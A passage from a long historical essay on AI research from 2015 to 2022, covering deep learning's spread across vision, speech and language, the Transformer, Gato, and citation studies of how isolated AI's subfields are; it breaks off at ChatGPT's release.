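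OpenAI followed in December 2015, as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced pledges of $1 billion. They said they wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make a financial return. In 2018 OpenAI published a charter that stated its mission in terms of AGI. By then Baum had listed DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project as the three largest AGI projects in the world.

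Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI could work on a long project without applying for grants or satisfying a university's promotion committee. The heads of the two laboratories could also move a whole group to a neglected method at once, as Kitcher's laboratory director could. But both laboratories still partly belonged to the academic world, since they hired from universities, published at the machine learning conferences and relied on benchmarks to show that their methods worked.

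One of DeepMind's early successes was close to the video-game scenario from the Knoxville workshop. In 2015 its researchers reported in *Nature* that a single learning method, given only the screen image and the score, had learned to play 49 Atari games, many of them as well as a professional games tester. But they had to train a new network for each game, and a network trained on one game could not play another. The method was more general than the networks it produced, as was also the case with AlphaGo a year later.

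The two laboratories grew once someone was willing to fund them, even though they began with no agreed measure of general intelligence and no proof that it was within reach. This suggests that the lack of a measure was less of a barrier than Adams and colleagues believed. But funding may not have been enough by itself, because DeepMind grew in the same years that deep learning systems began to win contests in vision and speech. A company with the same aim and the same money in 1995 might have found no method worth spending it on.

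## One method spreads across the subfields, 2012 to 2022

In 2010 most subfields of AI had their own techniques. By 2022 researchers in vision, speech, language and parts of robotics were using similar neural networks, and DeepMind had trained a single network on about 600 tasks. Deep learning took over one subfield at a time, usually by outperforming specialized methods on the subfield's own benchmark, rather than through the planned reunion that Sloman and Brachman had called for.

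### Image recognition in 2012

The turning point in vision came in 2012, at an annual contest in which programs had to identify what was in a photograph. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each new picture, and its "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won using neural networks, with an error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

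Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that the 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a much larger collection of images. One network alone had an error rate of 18.2%, still low enough to win easily.

The runner-up relied on features that people had designed. A feature is a measurement, such as the pattern of edges around a point, that a program takes from an image before trying to recognise anything. Vision researchers had spent years inventing good features, and used machine learning only to decide how much weight to give each one.

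The Toronto network started from the raw pixels. Its first layer slid 96 small filters across the picture, and later layers combined the results. An algorithm called backpropagation calculated how the network's error depended on each of its 60 million adjustable weights, and the training program then changed every weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error. After five or six days of training on two graphics cards, many of the filters detected patches of colour or edges at particular angles, though nobody had designed them to.

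When one network does everything between the pixels and the answer, backpropagation also solves the cup-fetching robot's problem of finding which part was at fault. It works out how each part of the network should change.

Some knowledge about images remained in the design. Convolution, which applies the same filter across the whole image, assumes that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The Toronto group also trained the network on mirror images, because they knew that a mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat.

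At about the same time, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators. According to the Toronto group, the reviewers objected that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. People who complain about silos have this kind of gatekeeping in mind, though the story comes from the winning side. The rejection probably caused little delay, since more open-minded reviewers could not have supplied the labelled data and computing power that neural networks needed. The Toronto group wrote that networks had disappointed in the 1980s because they needed far more of both, and that vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two of the contest.

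Vision researchers had resisted neural networks, and the contest that changed their minds came from their own subfield. Fei-Fei Li's group had built ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the contest. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, attribute much of the progress in recognising objects to researchers concentrating on a few critical problems.

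### Speech and translation

Speech recognition had already given up much of its specialised knowledge once. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes how entrants in DARPA's competition of the 1970s programmed in what they knew about words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract, and how statistical methods then overtook them. This account simplifies the history, since Harpy, the most successful system in the programme, still depended on designers who listed the sentences it could recognise. But statistical methods did become dominant in the following decades. They treated speech as a chain of hidden states, each with a certain chance of producing a certain sound.

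People still had to supply a list of phonemes and a pronunciation dictionary. Around 2010, deep networks took over matching sounds to states. Later networks converted sound directly to text and no longer needed the dictionary.

Machine translation changed in a similar way. The statistical systems of the 2000s had one component to match words and phrases between the languages, another to put them in order and a third to judge whether the result was fluent. From about 2014 researchers replaced all three with one network trained on sentences paired with their translations.

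The first of these networks were recurrent, meaning they took in a sentence one word at a time and updated a running summary after each word. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains two problems this caused. Information from early words tended to get lost, and training was hard to divide among many processors, because a computer can't calculate the summary after the hundredth word until it has the one after the ninety-ninth.

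### The Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), written by eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer. This network has no running summary and relies instead on an operation called attention to relate the words of a sentence to one another.

Take the sentence "The robot washed the cup because it was dirty." The network represents every word as a list of numbers, from which it calculates three further lists: a query, a key and a value. To update the word "it", the network does the following:

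1. It multiplies the query for "it" by the key for each word, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives each word a score.
2. It divides the scores by √*d*, where *d* is the length of a key. Without this step, long lists would produce very large scores, which make training difficult.
3. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax.
4. It adds up the values of all the words in proportion to these weights. The total helps to form the new representation of "it".

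Suppose the scaled scores are 2 for "cup", 1 for "robot" and 0 for "washed", and ignore the other words. The weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so most of what the network adds to "it" comes from "cup". Training adjusts the numbers that produce the queries and keys until the weights are useful for translation, so no one has to write a rule about pronouns.

If *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of the whole sentence, the calculation is

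Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *K*ᵀ is the table of keys turned on its side. A computer can do this for all the words at once, which suits graphics chips. The disadvantage is that the network compares every word with every other. A text of 1,000 words needs a million comparisons, and a text twice as long needs four million.

Attention has so little that is specific to language built into it that it does not use word order. Vaswani and colleagues therefore had to add a signal that marks each word's position.

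They tested the network on a standard translation benchmark using BLEU, a score based on how many short sequences of words a translation shares with one by a person. The Transformer scored 28.4 from English to German. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a group of networks trained with more than three times as much computation. All the systems in this comparison were neural, so the scores don't show how much the Transformer improved on the older statistical translators. The Transformer also did well at identifying the grammatical structure of English sentences, a task that had its own specialists.

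### Language models before tasks

Until about 2018, language researchers usually trained a different model for each task, such as answering questions or judging whether a review was favourable, and each model needed examples that people had labelled. This changed with models such as Google's BERT. Google's researchers first trained BERT to fill in missing words in ordinary text, as in "I like ___ sprouts", which needed no labels because the text already contained the answers. Other researchers could then adapt the trained model to their own task with far fewer labelled examples.

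GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, often didn't need that second round of training. It had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, and was trained to predict the next word. A user could describe a task in ordinary English, perhaps with a few examples, and GPT-3 would often do a passable job, even though OpenAI had not trained it specifically for most of these tasks.

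In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) named systems of this kind "foundation models". They wrote that before 2019 this form of training had been a "subarea" of language research, and that afterwards it became more of a "substrate". By 2021 almost all the best language systems were adaptations of a few models. Researchers who specialised in question answering no longer needed a special design for it, and started from the same models as colleagues working on other language tasks. According to *Computer Audition* (2024), the practice of starting from a shared, already trained network spread from vision to language and then to audio.

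### Pictures as sentences

Vision researchers had kept convolution, a network design that builds in knowledge about images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this was necessary. The group, at Google, changed a standard Transformer as little as possible. They cut each picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and gave the network the squares in place of words.

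Using squares reduced the computation needed. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 pixels, so comparing every pixel with every other would take about 2.5 billion comparisons. Comparing its 196 squares takes only about 38,000. The network started training with no information about which squares were next to each other and had to learn this from examples.

With 1.3 million training pictures, the Transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 303 million, it caught up with the best of them and needed less computation:

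| System | Type of network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Training cost (days on one core of a Google AI chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Vision Transformer | Transformer | 88.6% | 2,500 |
| Noisy Student | Convolutional | 88.5% | 12,300 |
| Big Transfer | Convolutional | 87.5% | 9,900 |

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where inductive bias means the assumptions built into a design. In their own results, however, the assumptions behind convolution still helped when only a million pictures were available, and the set of 303 million was a private Google collection. The lead in accuracy was tiny. The saving in computation was larger, but they warned that it could partly reflect other differences in how each group trained its network.

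### Gato and the claim that "the game is over"

In September 2021 AI100's panel judged that every leading AI application was still narrow. It saw progress towards generality in three abilities: learning without labels, learning many tasks without extensive retraining for each, and applying old skills to new situations. The panel called Transformers a promising tool because they could handle many kinds of data. But it thought AI was still very far from human common sense and might never acquire it without closer contact with the physical world.

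Eight months later, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind addressed the second of these abilities directly in *A Generalist Agent*, training one Transformer, called Gato, on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, describe pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato used the same weights for every task, whereas DeepMind's earlier Atari program had needed a new network for each game.

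To make this possible, Reed and colleagues converted all the data into one kind of sequence:

| Data | What Gato received |
|---|---|
| Text | Pieces of words from a vocabulary of 32,000 |
| Pictures | Squares of 16 × 16 pixels |
| Button presses in games | Whole numbers below 1,024 |
| Positions and forces of a robot's joints | Measurements rounded to one of 1,024 levels |

Gato learned to predict the next word or action in these sequences. Its prediction was a piece of text if the sequence came from a conversation, or a number that moved the arm if it came from a robot. Researchers usually began a game or robot task by giving Gato part of a successful demonstration, so that its predictions would fit the task.

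Reed and colleagues scored each control task so that random actions earned 0% and a specialist program earned 100%. Gato scored more than 50% on over 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design and size trained only on Atari did so at 44. Reed and colleagues thought a larger Gato might do as well as the Atari-only network, but they had limited it to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a real robot without delay.

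Gato removed the need for a different network design in each domain, but it still depended on specialist programs. Researchers had trained these programs separately to play games and control simulated bodies, and Gato learned those tasks by imitating them.

Reed and colleagues also tested whether knowledge from one domain helped in another. They withheld four tasks, then trained a smaller version of Gato on each one with a limited number of demonstrations. Earlier training on all the other data gave the best results for balancing a pole and for an assembly task with a robot arm. Earlier training on only pictures and text didn't help with the pole, and it made the assembly task harder to learn. It helped with a game about collecting apples, perhaps because the game's images looked fairly natural. For a boxing game, a network with no earlier training learned best.

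The most encouraging result came from a real robot. Gato's training data showed the robot stacking only red blocks on blue ones. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained on the task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts.

After Gato's release, Nando de Freitas, one of the senior researchers on the project, declared that "the game is over" in the search for general intelligence and that the remaining work was mainly a matter of scale. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long criticised deep learning, replied in Scientific American with *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*. He pointed out that two of Gato's three captions for a photograph of a baseball pitcher mentioned players who were not in the picture. He added that Gato could perform all the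 tasks DeepMind reported, but rarely as well as other systems of the time.

Marcus objected more broadly that deep learning remained unreliable in unfamiliar situations, especially when familiar things appeared in a new combination. The picture generator DALL-E 2 couldn't tell a red cube on a blue cube from a blue cube on a red one. Tesla's autopilot could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but one car didn't slow down as it drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign.

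He also accused companies of replacing peer review with press releases, but that charge fits Gato poorly. Reed and colleagues submitted their paper to open review, and the captions he criticised came from that paper, which printed the first three for each picture instead of the best ones.

Marcus had the stronger argument on the main point. The evidence that scale would be enough came from three networks, the largest about fifteen times the size of the smallest. The larger ones did better on the training tasks and, in simulation, generally needed fewer demonstrations to learn to stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes. But a new shape in a familiar task is a much smaller change than the unexpected situations Marcus had in mind. His forecast that general human-level AI was probably still decades away was less secure, because individual failures of this kind proved a poor guide to the systems companies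 built after 2022.

### Building blocks or computing power

Two essays from 2019 gave different explanations of what stood between this progress and general intelligence. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argued that most machine learning researchers were following an unstated plan in which they would first find all the building blocks of intelligence and someone would later combine them into a working machine. Nearly every paper introduced or improved a single block, and efforts to combine even six to thirteen of them were rare.

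Clune's blocks are smaller than the subfields. His partial list has nearly sixty, including attention, convolution, kinds of memory and ways of exploring an unfamiliar environment. He gave three reasons why combining them would be hard: there are many ways to do it, a version of one block may work well with some blocks and badly with others, and a machine with hundreds of interacting parts would be very difficult to debug.

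Among *n* blocks there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 13 blocks have 78 and 30 blocks have 435. If each of the 30 comes in three versions, each pair has nine possible combinations, and testing them all would take 3,915 experiments. Those experiments would still miss effects that appear only when three or more blocks work together.

Clune thought the organisation of research made this worse. Universities and journals reward small teams that publish a few papers a year, while the second stage might need a very large team for years or decades, like the Apollo programme. Even DeepMind and OpenAI mostly had small teams on separate projects. Brachman had made a similar complaint about the subfields, but Clune drew a different conclusion. He wanted researchers to leave most of the design to algorithms, which would search for network designs, learn how to learn, and generate their own training tasks.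 Evolution had produced human intelligence in roughly this way, though with an enormous amount of computation. He thought this route was more likely to succeed first, but was very unsure.

Sutton thought researchers should stop trying to build in the contents of minds. He described a pattern that had recurred over seventy years of AI. Researchers put their own knowledge into a program, which helps immediately and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from a method that uses much more computation. In chess that method was massive search, and in Go it was search combined with learning from games the program played against itself.

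His explanation is that computing power gets cheaper over a period slightly longer than a research project. Suppose its cost halves every two years, and a piece of chess knowledge makes a program ten times as efficient. The program has a decisive advantage in this year's tournament, but in less than seven years a rival without the knowledge can buy ten times the computation for the same money. The knowledge becomes a handicap if it also makes the program harder to scale up.

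Sutton's account held up well over the next three years. He had written that modern vision networks kept little built-in knowledge apart from convolution and certain invariances, and the next year Dosovitskiy and colleagues did without convolution. But his examples are all past successes, and "the long run" has no fixed length, so it is hard to count a failure against him. He also said little about where training data comes from. People labelled ImageNet and wrote the text used to train GPT-3, so much of the human knowledge that researchers no longer programmed into the networks came in through the data.

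Clune cited Sutton and agreed with him about the historical pattern. They differed more about what was missing, and the Transformer fits neither essay perfectly. Its designers combined attention by hand, as in Clune's second stage, with several other items on his list, including shortcuts between layers, a way of keeping numbers within a convenient range, and a particular training algorithm. But this took only eight people, and most later progress came from making the result larger and giving it more data. GPT-3 and Gato did not need the hundreds of blocks that Clune feared someone would have to assemble, though neither had general intelligence.

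### The cost of sharing one method

Bommasani and colleagues called the convergence "homogenization" and saw three stages in it. Machine learning let many applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning let them share a network design, and foundation models let them share the trained model itself. Applications built on the same model can all benefit when it improves, but they can also inherit its flaws.

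Employers that adapt the same model may all reject the same good applicants. Suppose three employers use software that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, all three will reject one good applicant in a thousand. If they all adapt the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, all three will reject a hundred in a thousand. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested a related case and found that systems that share training data appear more likely to fail the same people.

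Researchers can also become too alike in their methods. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* complained that it had become difficult to publish anything that didn't involve neural networks, and that courses often ignored older techniques. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) warns that homogenisation can lock in one approach. Kitcher's chemists had the same problem when they all chose X-rays. The old subfields had at least kept several methods alive, just as a few groups had kept deep learning alive by continuing to work on neural networks when they were unpopular.

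Control of the method also shifted. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, expected a few very large models, controlled by a few corporations, to replace many small ones. Google's private collection of 303 million pictures was an early sign. University researchers could use the Vision Transformer's design but could not repeat the experiment that produced its best result.

### Did someone have to design the whole?

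Those who called for integration had mostly assumed that researchers would build vision, language and planning separately and then design a way to join them. The decade after 2012 counts against that assumption. Reed and colleagues, for example, made Gato by putting different kinds of data into a common format and training one network on all of it.

Training all the layers together also dealt with Stuart Sutherland's point that the early stages of seeing need information from the later ones. When a deep network misnames an object in training, the error changes the weights that detect the object's edges. The early layers so learn to detect features the later ones can use, without anyone specifying those features.

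But someone still had to work on the system as a whole. Reed and colleagues chose the common format, decided how much of each kind of data to use and kept the network small enough to control a robot. These were integration decisions, though they concerned data more than modules. Brachman had argued that a field divided by component has no place for such work. This example fits his argument, since it came from a company whose stated aim was general intelligence.

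Learning also hadn't removed the integration problem by 2022. The Tesla's software could recognise the person and the sign but not what they meant together, much as the expert systems in DARPA's Pilot's Associate had failed. Gato's scores came mostly from separate tasks, so a high total didn't show that it could combine its abilities in one task, such as fetching a cup from an unfamiliar kitchen.

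The decade also changes the account of how the division into subfields might have delayed work on general intelligence. If the parts didn't need to be assembled by hand, the subfields lost little by leaving them separate. They may have lost more by refining techniques that later became obsolete, which Sutton called a "colossal waste" of researchers' time. Yet those techniques were the best available while computing power was scarce, and the specialists' datasets and benchmarks remained useful. The Toronto network depended on ImageNet for its training images, and Gato learned by imitating specialist programs.

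## Do the subfields read one another? Citation evidence up to 2024

By 2022, vision and language researchers were using much the same neural networks, but researchers can share a method without reading one another's work. A vision researcher can download a Transformer and adapt it to photographs without ever opening the proceedings of a language conference. The claim that AI's subfields are closed to one another is partly a claim about what researchers read, and the most extensive record of that is their papers' reference lists.

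### Comparing citations with chance

A simple count of citations can mislead, because subfields differ in size. Language researchers may cite few vision papers only because there are few to cite. The observed-to-expected citation ratio allows for this. For citations from field A to field B, it is

*R* = *O* / (*C* × *s*)

- *O* is the number of times that papers in A cite papers in B.
- *C* is the number of citations that papers in A make to anything in the collection.
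- *s* is B's share of the papers in the collection.

If authors in A chose papers to cite at random, B would get *C* × *s* citations, so a ratio of 1 means chance level.

Suppose vision papers are 30% of a collection, and language papers cite them at a ratio of 0.06. If references were chosen at random, 30% of the language papers' references within the collection would be to vision papers. The actual share is 0.06 × 30%, or about 1.8%.

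The maximum ratio depends on a field's share of the papers. A field with 30% of the papers would have a ratio of about 3.3 if it received every citation, while a field with 7% would have a ratio of about 14. This makes ratios hard to compare between collections with different mixes of papers.

A paper on parsing sentences should mostly cite other papers on parsing, so any sensible subfield will cite itself more than chance would predict (a ratio above 1). Ratios near 0 between two subfields that could learn from each other are better evidence of silos than high self-citation is.

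### Language and vision

The ratio of 0.06 comes from *How Does Research Evolve?*, for which Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024. About 41% came from language conferences and journals, 30% from vision conferences and 29% from the machine learning conference NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems). They linked the papers in two ways.

Their main network consists of links that software inferred from the papers' text, rather than ordinary citations. The software searched for sentences in which researchers admitted a limitation, proposed future work, disputed a result or described one thing as the cause of another. A language model checked that the surrounding text supported each sentence, and the software then linked the paper to others on similar subjects. It also linked papers with very similar abstracts, which brought the total to 573,126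 links. When three people checked a sample of 300, the majority agreed fully with the software's label for about 80%.

As a check, they built a second network from the actual reference lists of 21,633 of the papers. It has 138,049 citations, and the median paper cites only four others in the collection. The two networks gave these ratios for 2022 to 2024:

| Direction | Similarity network | Real citations |
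|---|---|---|
| Language to vision | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Vision to language | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Machine learning to language | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Machine learning to vision | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Vision to machine learning | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Each field to itself | 2.07 to 2.71 | 1.99 to 2.26 |

Multiplying the ratios for real citations by each field's share of the papers gives approximate percentages. Of the references language papers made within the collection, about 82% went to other language papers, 2% to vision papers and the remaining 16% to machine learning papers. For vision papers, 64% went to other vision papers, 32% to machine learning and 5% to language.

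In the real citation data, vision papers cite machine learning slightly more often than chance would predict, as Muntakim and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis. Their conclusion that all six flows between different fields are below chance is true only of the similarity network, which links papers that resemble each other. The real citations are better evidence, because a similarity network will tend to link language papers to other language papers, whatever their authors have read.

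The gap between language and vision appears in both networks and is too large to be an artifact of the method. Muntakim and colleagues also found the same general separation in 2015–2018 and 2019–2021, so the spread of the Transformer from language to vision did not bring the two literatures together. Vision and machine learning are less separate, since one takes a third of its references from the other.

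### Changes since 2000

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, using a larger collection of 106,622 papers published by 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They sorted the conferences into five groups: general AI, vision, machine learning, language, and web search and information retrieval.

Over the whole period, vision papers cited other vision papers about 5.3 times as often as expected by chance. The ratio was 4.6 for language papers citing language and 4.4 for search papers citing their own group. Vision papers citing machine learning, at 1.1, were the only case of one group citing another clearly more than chance. Machine learning papers cited each of the other groups at a ratio of 0.3 or less, and drew heavily on statistics instead. Ideas about method therefore seem to have moved mainly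 from machine learning to the other groups.

The hopeful part is how the ratios changed:

| Direction | Early 2000s | Early 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| General AI conferences to themselves | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Vision to vision | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Vision to machine learning | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Language to machine learning | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Self-citation ratios fell in most groups, and Li and colleagues infer that subfields which had been fairly independent became open and interdisciplinary. The growing attention to machine learning fits that view. But the ratio rose in vision, the group with the most papers. Li and colleagues suggest that vision quickly settled on a standard way of doing research, so most of the relevant work was in vision itself.

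They also measured how widely each paper's references were spread across academic disciplines, using Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of references that go to each discipline. The score is 0 if every reference goes to one discipline, and it rises as the references spread out. Machine learning averaged about 1.9 and the other groups about 1.5. With natural logarithms, a paper would score 1.5 by dividing its references evenly among four or five disciplines. These scores hardly changed between 2000 and 2024, which is difficult to square with the conclusion that AI's subfields came to rely more on outside knowledge.

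The ratio for the general conferences, AAAI and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, may also have fallen because they became another place for specialists to publish rather than a place for them to meet. Cohen had used the AAAI conference in 1990 as a sample of AI research. By the 2020s, four of the five most-cited papers from the two conferences were about images, and the fifth was about forecasting from sequences of measurements. A vision paper will naturally cite work from vision conferences, even when it is sent to a general one.

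### Why the two teams disagree

Muntakim and colleagues ask how far citation is from chance at a given time, while Li and colleagues mostly ask in which direction it is changing. A subfield can become much more open and still cite itself far more than it cites any other.

They also define chance differently. Muntakim and colleagues start from the number of citations the citing field makes, as in the formula above. The formula that Li and colleagues give for the expected number is

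*E* = *T* × *a* × *s*

where *T* is the total number of citations made by all the fields together, *a* is the citing field's share of the papers and *s* is the cited field's share. This takes no account of the fact that papers in some fields make more citations than papers in others.

Suppose, for example, that a collection has equal numbers of vision and general AI papers, and each group makes 100 citations, 80 of them to itself. The expected number for each direction is 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50, so both groups have a self-citation ratio of 80/50, or 1.6. Reference lists in vision papers then grow longer, so the vision group makes 300 citations, 240 of them to itself, while the general group still makes 100. The expected number is now 400 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100. The ratio for vision rises to 2.4 and the ratio for general AI falls to 0.8, although both groups still give 80% of their citations to themselves.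 With the other team's formula, both ratios would have stayed at 1.6.

Something like this may have happened in the real data. The general conferences' citations to themselves fell to 0.4 of the expected number, and citations between them and the other groups were generally 0.2 to 0.6 of it. If the baseline allowed for how many citations a field makes, the field's ratios of actual to expected citations could not all be below 1, because citing one group less than expected means citing another more. Li and colleagues describe a baseline that keeps each subfield's citation totals fixed, which would avoid the problem, but their printed formula uses numbers of papers. If they calculated the ratios from that formula, the fall from 2.0 to 0.4 is weak evidence of openness, and vision's rise is weaker evidence of closure than it looks.

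The choice of baseline doesn't explain all of the difference between the two collections. Vision papers cite vision about six times as often as machine learning in the larger collection and about twice as often in the smaller one, and this comparison is the same with either formula. The collections cover different periods and conferences. Li and colleagues included three machine learning conferences, while Muntakim and colleagues used only NeurIPS and took roughly equal samples from each field and year.

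Missing data probably contributed too. Li and colleagues took their citations from OpenAlex, a free database that often keeps the preprint and conference versions of a paper as separate records. They report that "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, had 206,819 citations in Google Scholar, which combines versions, and 6,466 in OpenAlex. Their list of highly cited papers gives 21,210. They argue that these gaps have little effect on comparisons between subfields because all the data come from one source. That would be true if the gaps were spread evenly. But the Transformer paper counts as machine learning, and both language and vision researchers cite it, so losing most of its citations would make all three fields look more separate than they are.

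Both teams assign a paper to a subfield by where it appeared, which can overstate how much the subfields cite one another. The collection of Li and colleagues counts the Toronto group's image recognition network and Faster R-CNN, a method for finding objects in pictures, as machine learning because both were presented at NeurIPS. When a vision researcher cites either of them, it counts as a citation from vision to machine learning, even though the cited work is about vision.

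Neither study has a separate category for robotics, planning or knowledge representation. Some planning research appears at the general conferences, where these methods can't distinguish it from other work. The figures therefore can't show how divided planning and robotics are.

### Links with other sciences

Researchers have also measured how much AI cites other disciplines. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers on language processing published between 1965 and 2022. About 82% of the citations went to computer science, which includes AI. Linguistics received 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. Computer science's share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Linguistics received 60% of the citations to fields outside computer science in 2000, but only 27% in 2020.

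To put diversity into one number, they used the index

1 − Σ *p*²

where *p* is again the share of citations that goes to each discipline. It is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different disciplines. If half the citations go to linguistics and half to computer science, the index is 0.5. If the split is 10% and 90%, it is 0.18. For the papers that language researchers cited, the index fell by about 30% between 1980 and 2020. The average for 23 broad fields of study rose slightly over the same period.

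The share of language researchers' citations that went to other language-processing papers also rose, from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. Wahle and colleagues describe this as growing insularity, but they did not correct for the growth of the field. There were few language-processing papers to cite in 1980, so the share would have risen even if researchers' preferences had stayed the same. By 2022 it had only reached the average for the 23 fields. But most of those fields are as broad as medicine or mathematics, and a specialism that cites itself at the same rate as fields that broad is fairly inward-looking.

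The total also hides large differences between topics within language processing. About 66% of the citations in machine translation papers were to other machine translation papers, while only 6% of those in ethics papers were to other ethics papers. Translation researchers were an independent community before AI had conferences, and their papers still cite their own topic at the highest rate.

AI as a whole followed a similar course. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a Microsoft database to trace the field's references from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas recent ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the study, also writes on his page *evolution of AI* that the field has come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

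*Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (2012), an earlier comparison of journals, cites a finding that AI became a distinct specialty between 1986 and 1988, when the citation patterns of three of its journals converged. In 2011 the journal *Cognitive Science* was firmly among psychology journals in the citation network, while *Artificial Intelligence* was among AI journals. The split therefore took place when many of the specialist conferences were starting, long before deep learning.

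Morgan Frank and colleagues found that other fields, including the social sciences, did not cite AI research in proportion to its growing output. They thought AI researchers' preference for specialised conferences over journals made the work harder for outsiders to follow. Companies were also replacing universities at the centre of AI research, and social scientists were less likely to cite papers from companies. Frank worried in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that the social effects of a system might therefore go unnoticed until people were already using it. The evidence supports this concern but doesn't confirm it, because a sociologist can study a product's effects without citing the research behind it.

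Whether AI looks divided also depends on how finely the analyst divides it. Draux's *Fragmentation of AI research* maps citations among 172 fields of research from 2014 to 2023. AI, machine learning and computational mathematics are close together on this map, and AI is closer to computational mathematics than to machine learning. Computational chemistry is the isolated field, where less than 10% of citations go to AI or to machine learning. Draux's categories do not separate language from vision within AI, so the map would not show a gap between them.

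### What citations leave out

A method can spread across fields that do not cite each other. The most-cited language paper in the collection of Li and colleagues introduced BERT, and one of the most-cited vision papers introduced the Swin Transformer, which adapts the Transformer to images. A language researcher who cites BERT and a vision researcher who cites Swin are both using attention, but each citation stays within its own subfield. The ratio between language and vision can therefore be as low as 0.06 even though the two fields use closely related networks.

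Citations can also overstate how much one subfield learns from another. The paper introducing PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, is among the most-cited machine learning papers in the same collection. Vision researchers who cite it to say which software they used have not necessarily learned anything from machine learning research.

Li and colleagues also mapped papers by the similarity of their texts. The subfields formed separate clusters in 2000–2009. By 2020–2024 the clusters were less distinct, and vision and language, once far apart, had joined. Researchers in these two fields were apparently writing about more similar things while still citing mostly work from their own field.

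Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, studied about 26,000 neuroscience papers that used or discussed AI. These papers had spread to almost all the neuroscience journals in the study, but the researchers who wrote them had become more and more isolated in the co-authorship network. AI would have seemed integrated into neuroscience if the study had looked only at journals.

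Both 2026 studies rely mainly on conference papers, so they miss much of the work on general systems. DeepMind's paper on Gato, for example, appeared in a journal that neither study covers. They also miss reports that companies publish only on their own websites. Li and colleagues found that the share of machine learning papers with a company co-author dropped to 11% in 2020–2024, and suggested that companies were doing more of this research internally. If so, we can learn less from citation data about the most important systems in the years when those systems became more general.

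Citations also don't show that an inward-looking subfield is less productive. Vision became the most inward-looking of the five groups by Li and colleagues' ratios, but it was also the most successful by several of their other measures. The time its leading papers took to collect 100 citations fell from about 1,100 days to 400 in the 2010s. Seven of the ten fastest-growing topics that Muntakim and colleagues identified were in vision. A concentrated community with common benchmarks may work faster, as DARPA's speech researchers did. But these figures measure success within vision, and don't show whether anyone was learning to combine vision with language and planning.

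Wahle and colleagues came closest to testing whether reading widely benefits researchers. The most cited language papers from before 2000 generally drew on a wider range of disciplines than the rest, while the most cited papers from 2010 to 2020 drew on a narrower range than the rest. Broad reading may have become less useful once neural networks dominated the field. But language papers are cited mostly by other language researchers, who may have come to prefer papers that cite the work they already know.

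## General systems built inside a few companies, 2022 to 2026

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and follows instructions in conversation. It could do much of what separate groups of language researchers had been working on for years, so many of them had to find new problems. Language researchers still cited mostly one another between 2022 and 2024.

### ChatGPT and the language researchers

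Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers about this period. GPT-3 had already shocked some of them in 2020. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on his recent doctoral students' dissertation topics, and thought he could now reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, gave GPT-3 logic questions to show that it had only memorised its answers, and then had to admit to his group that he had been wrong.

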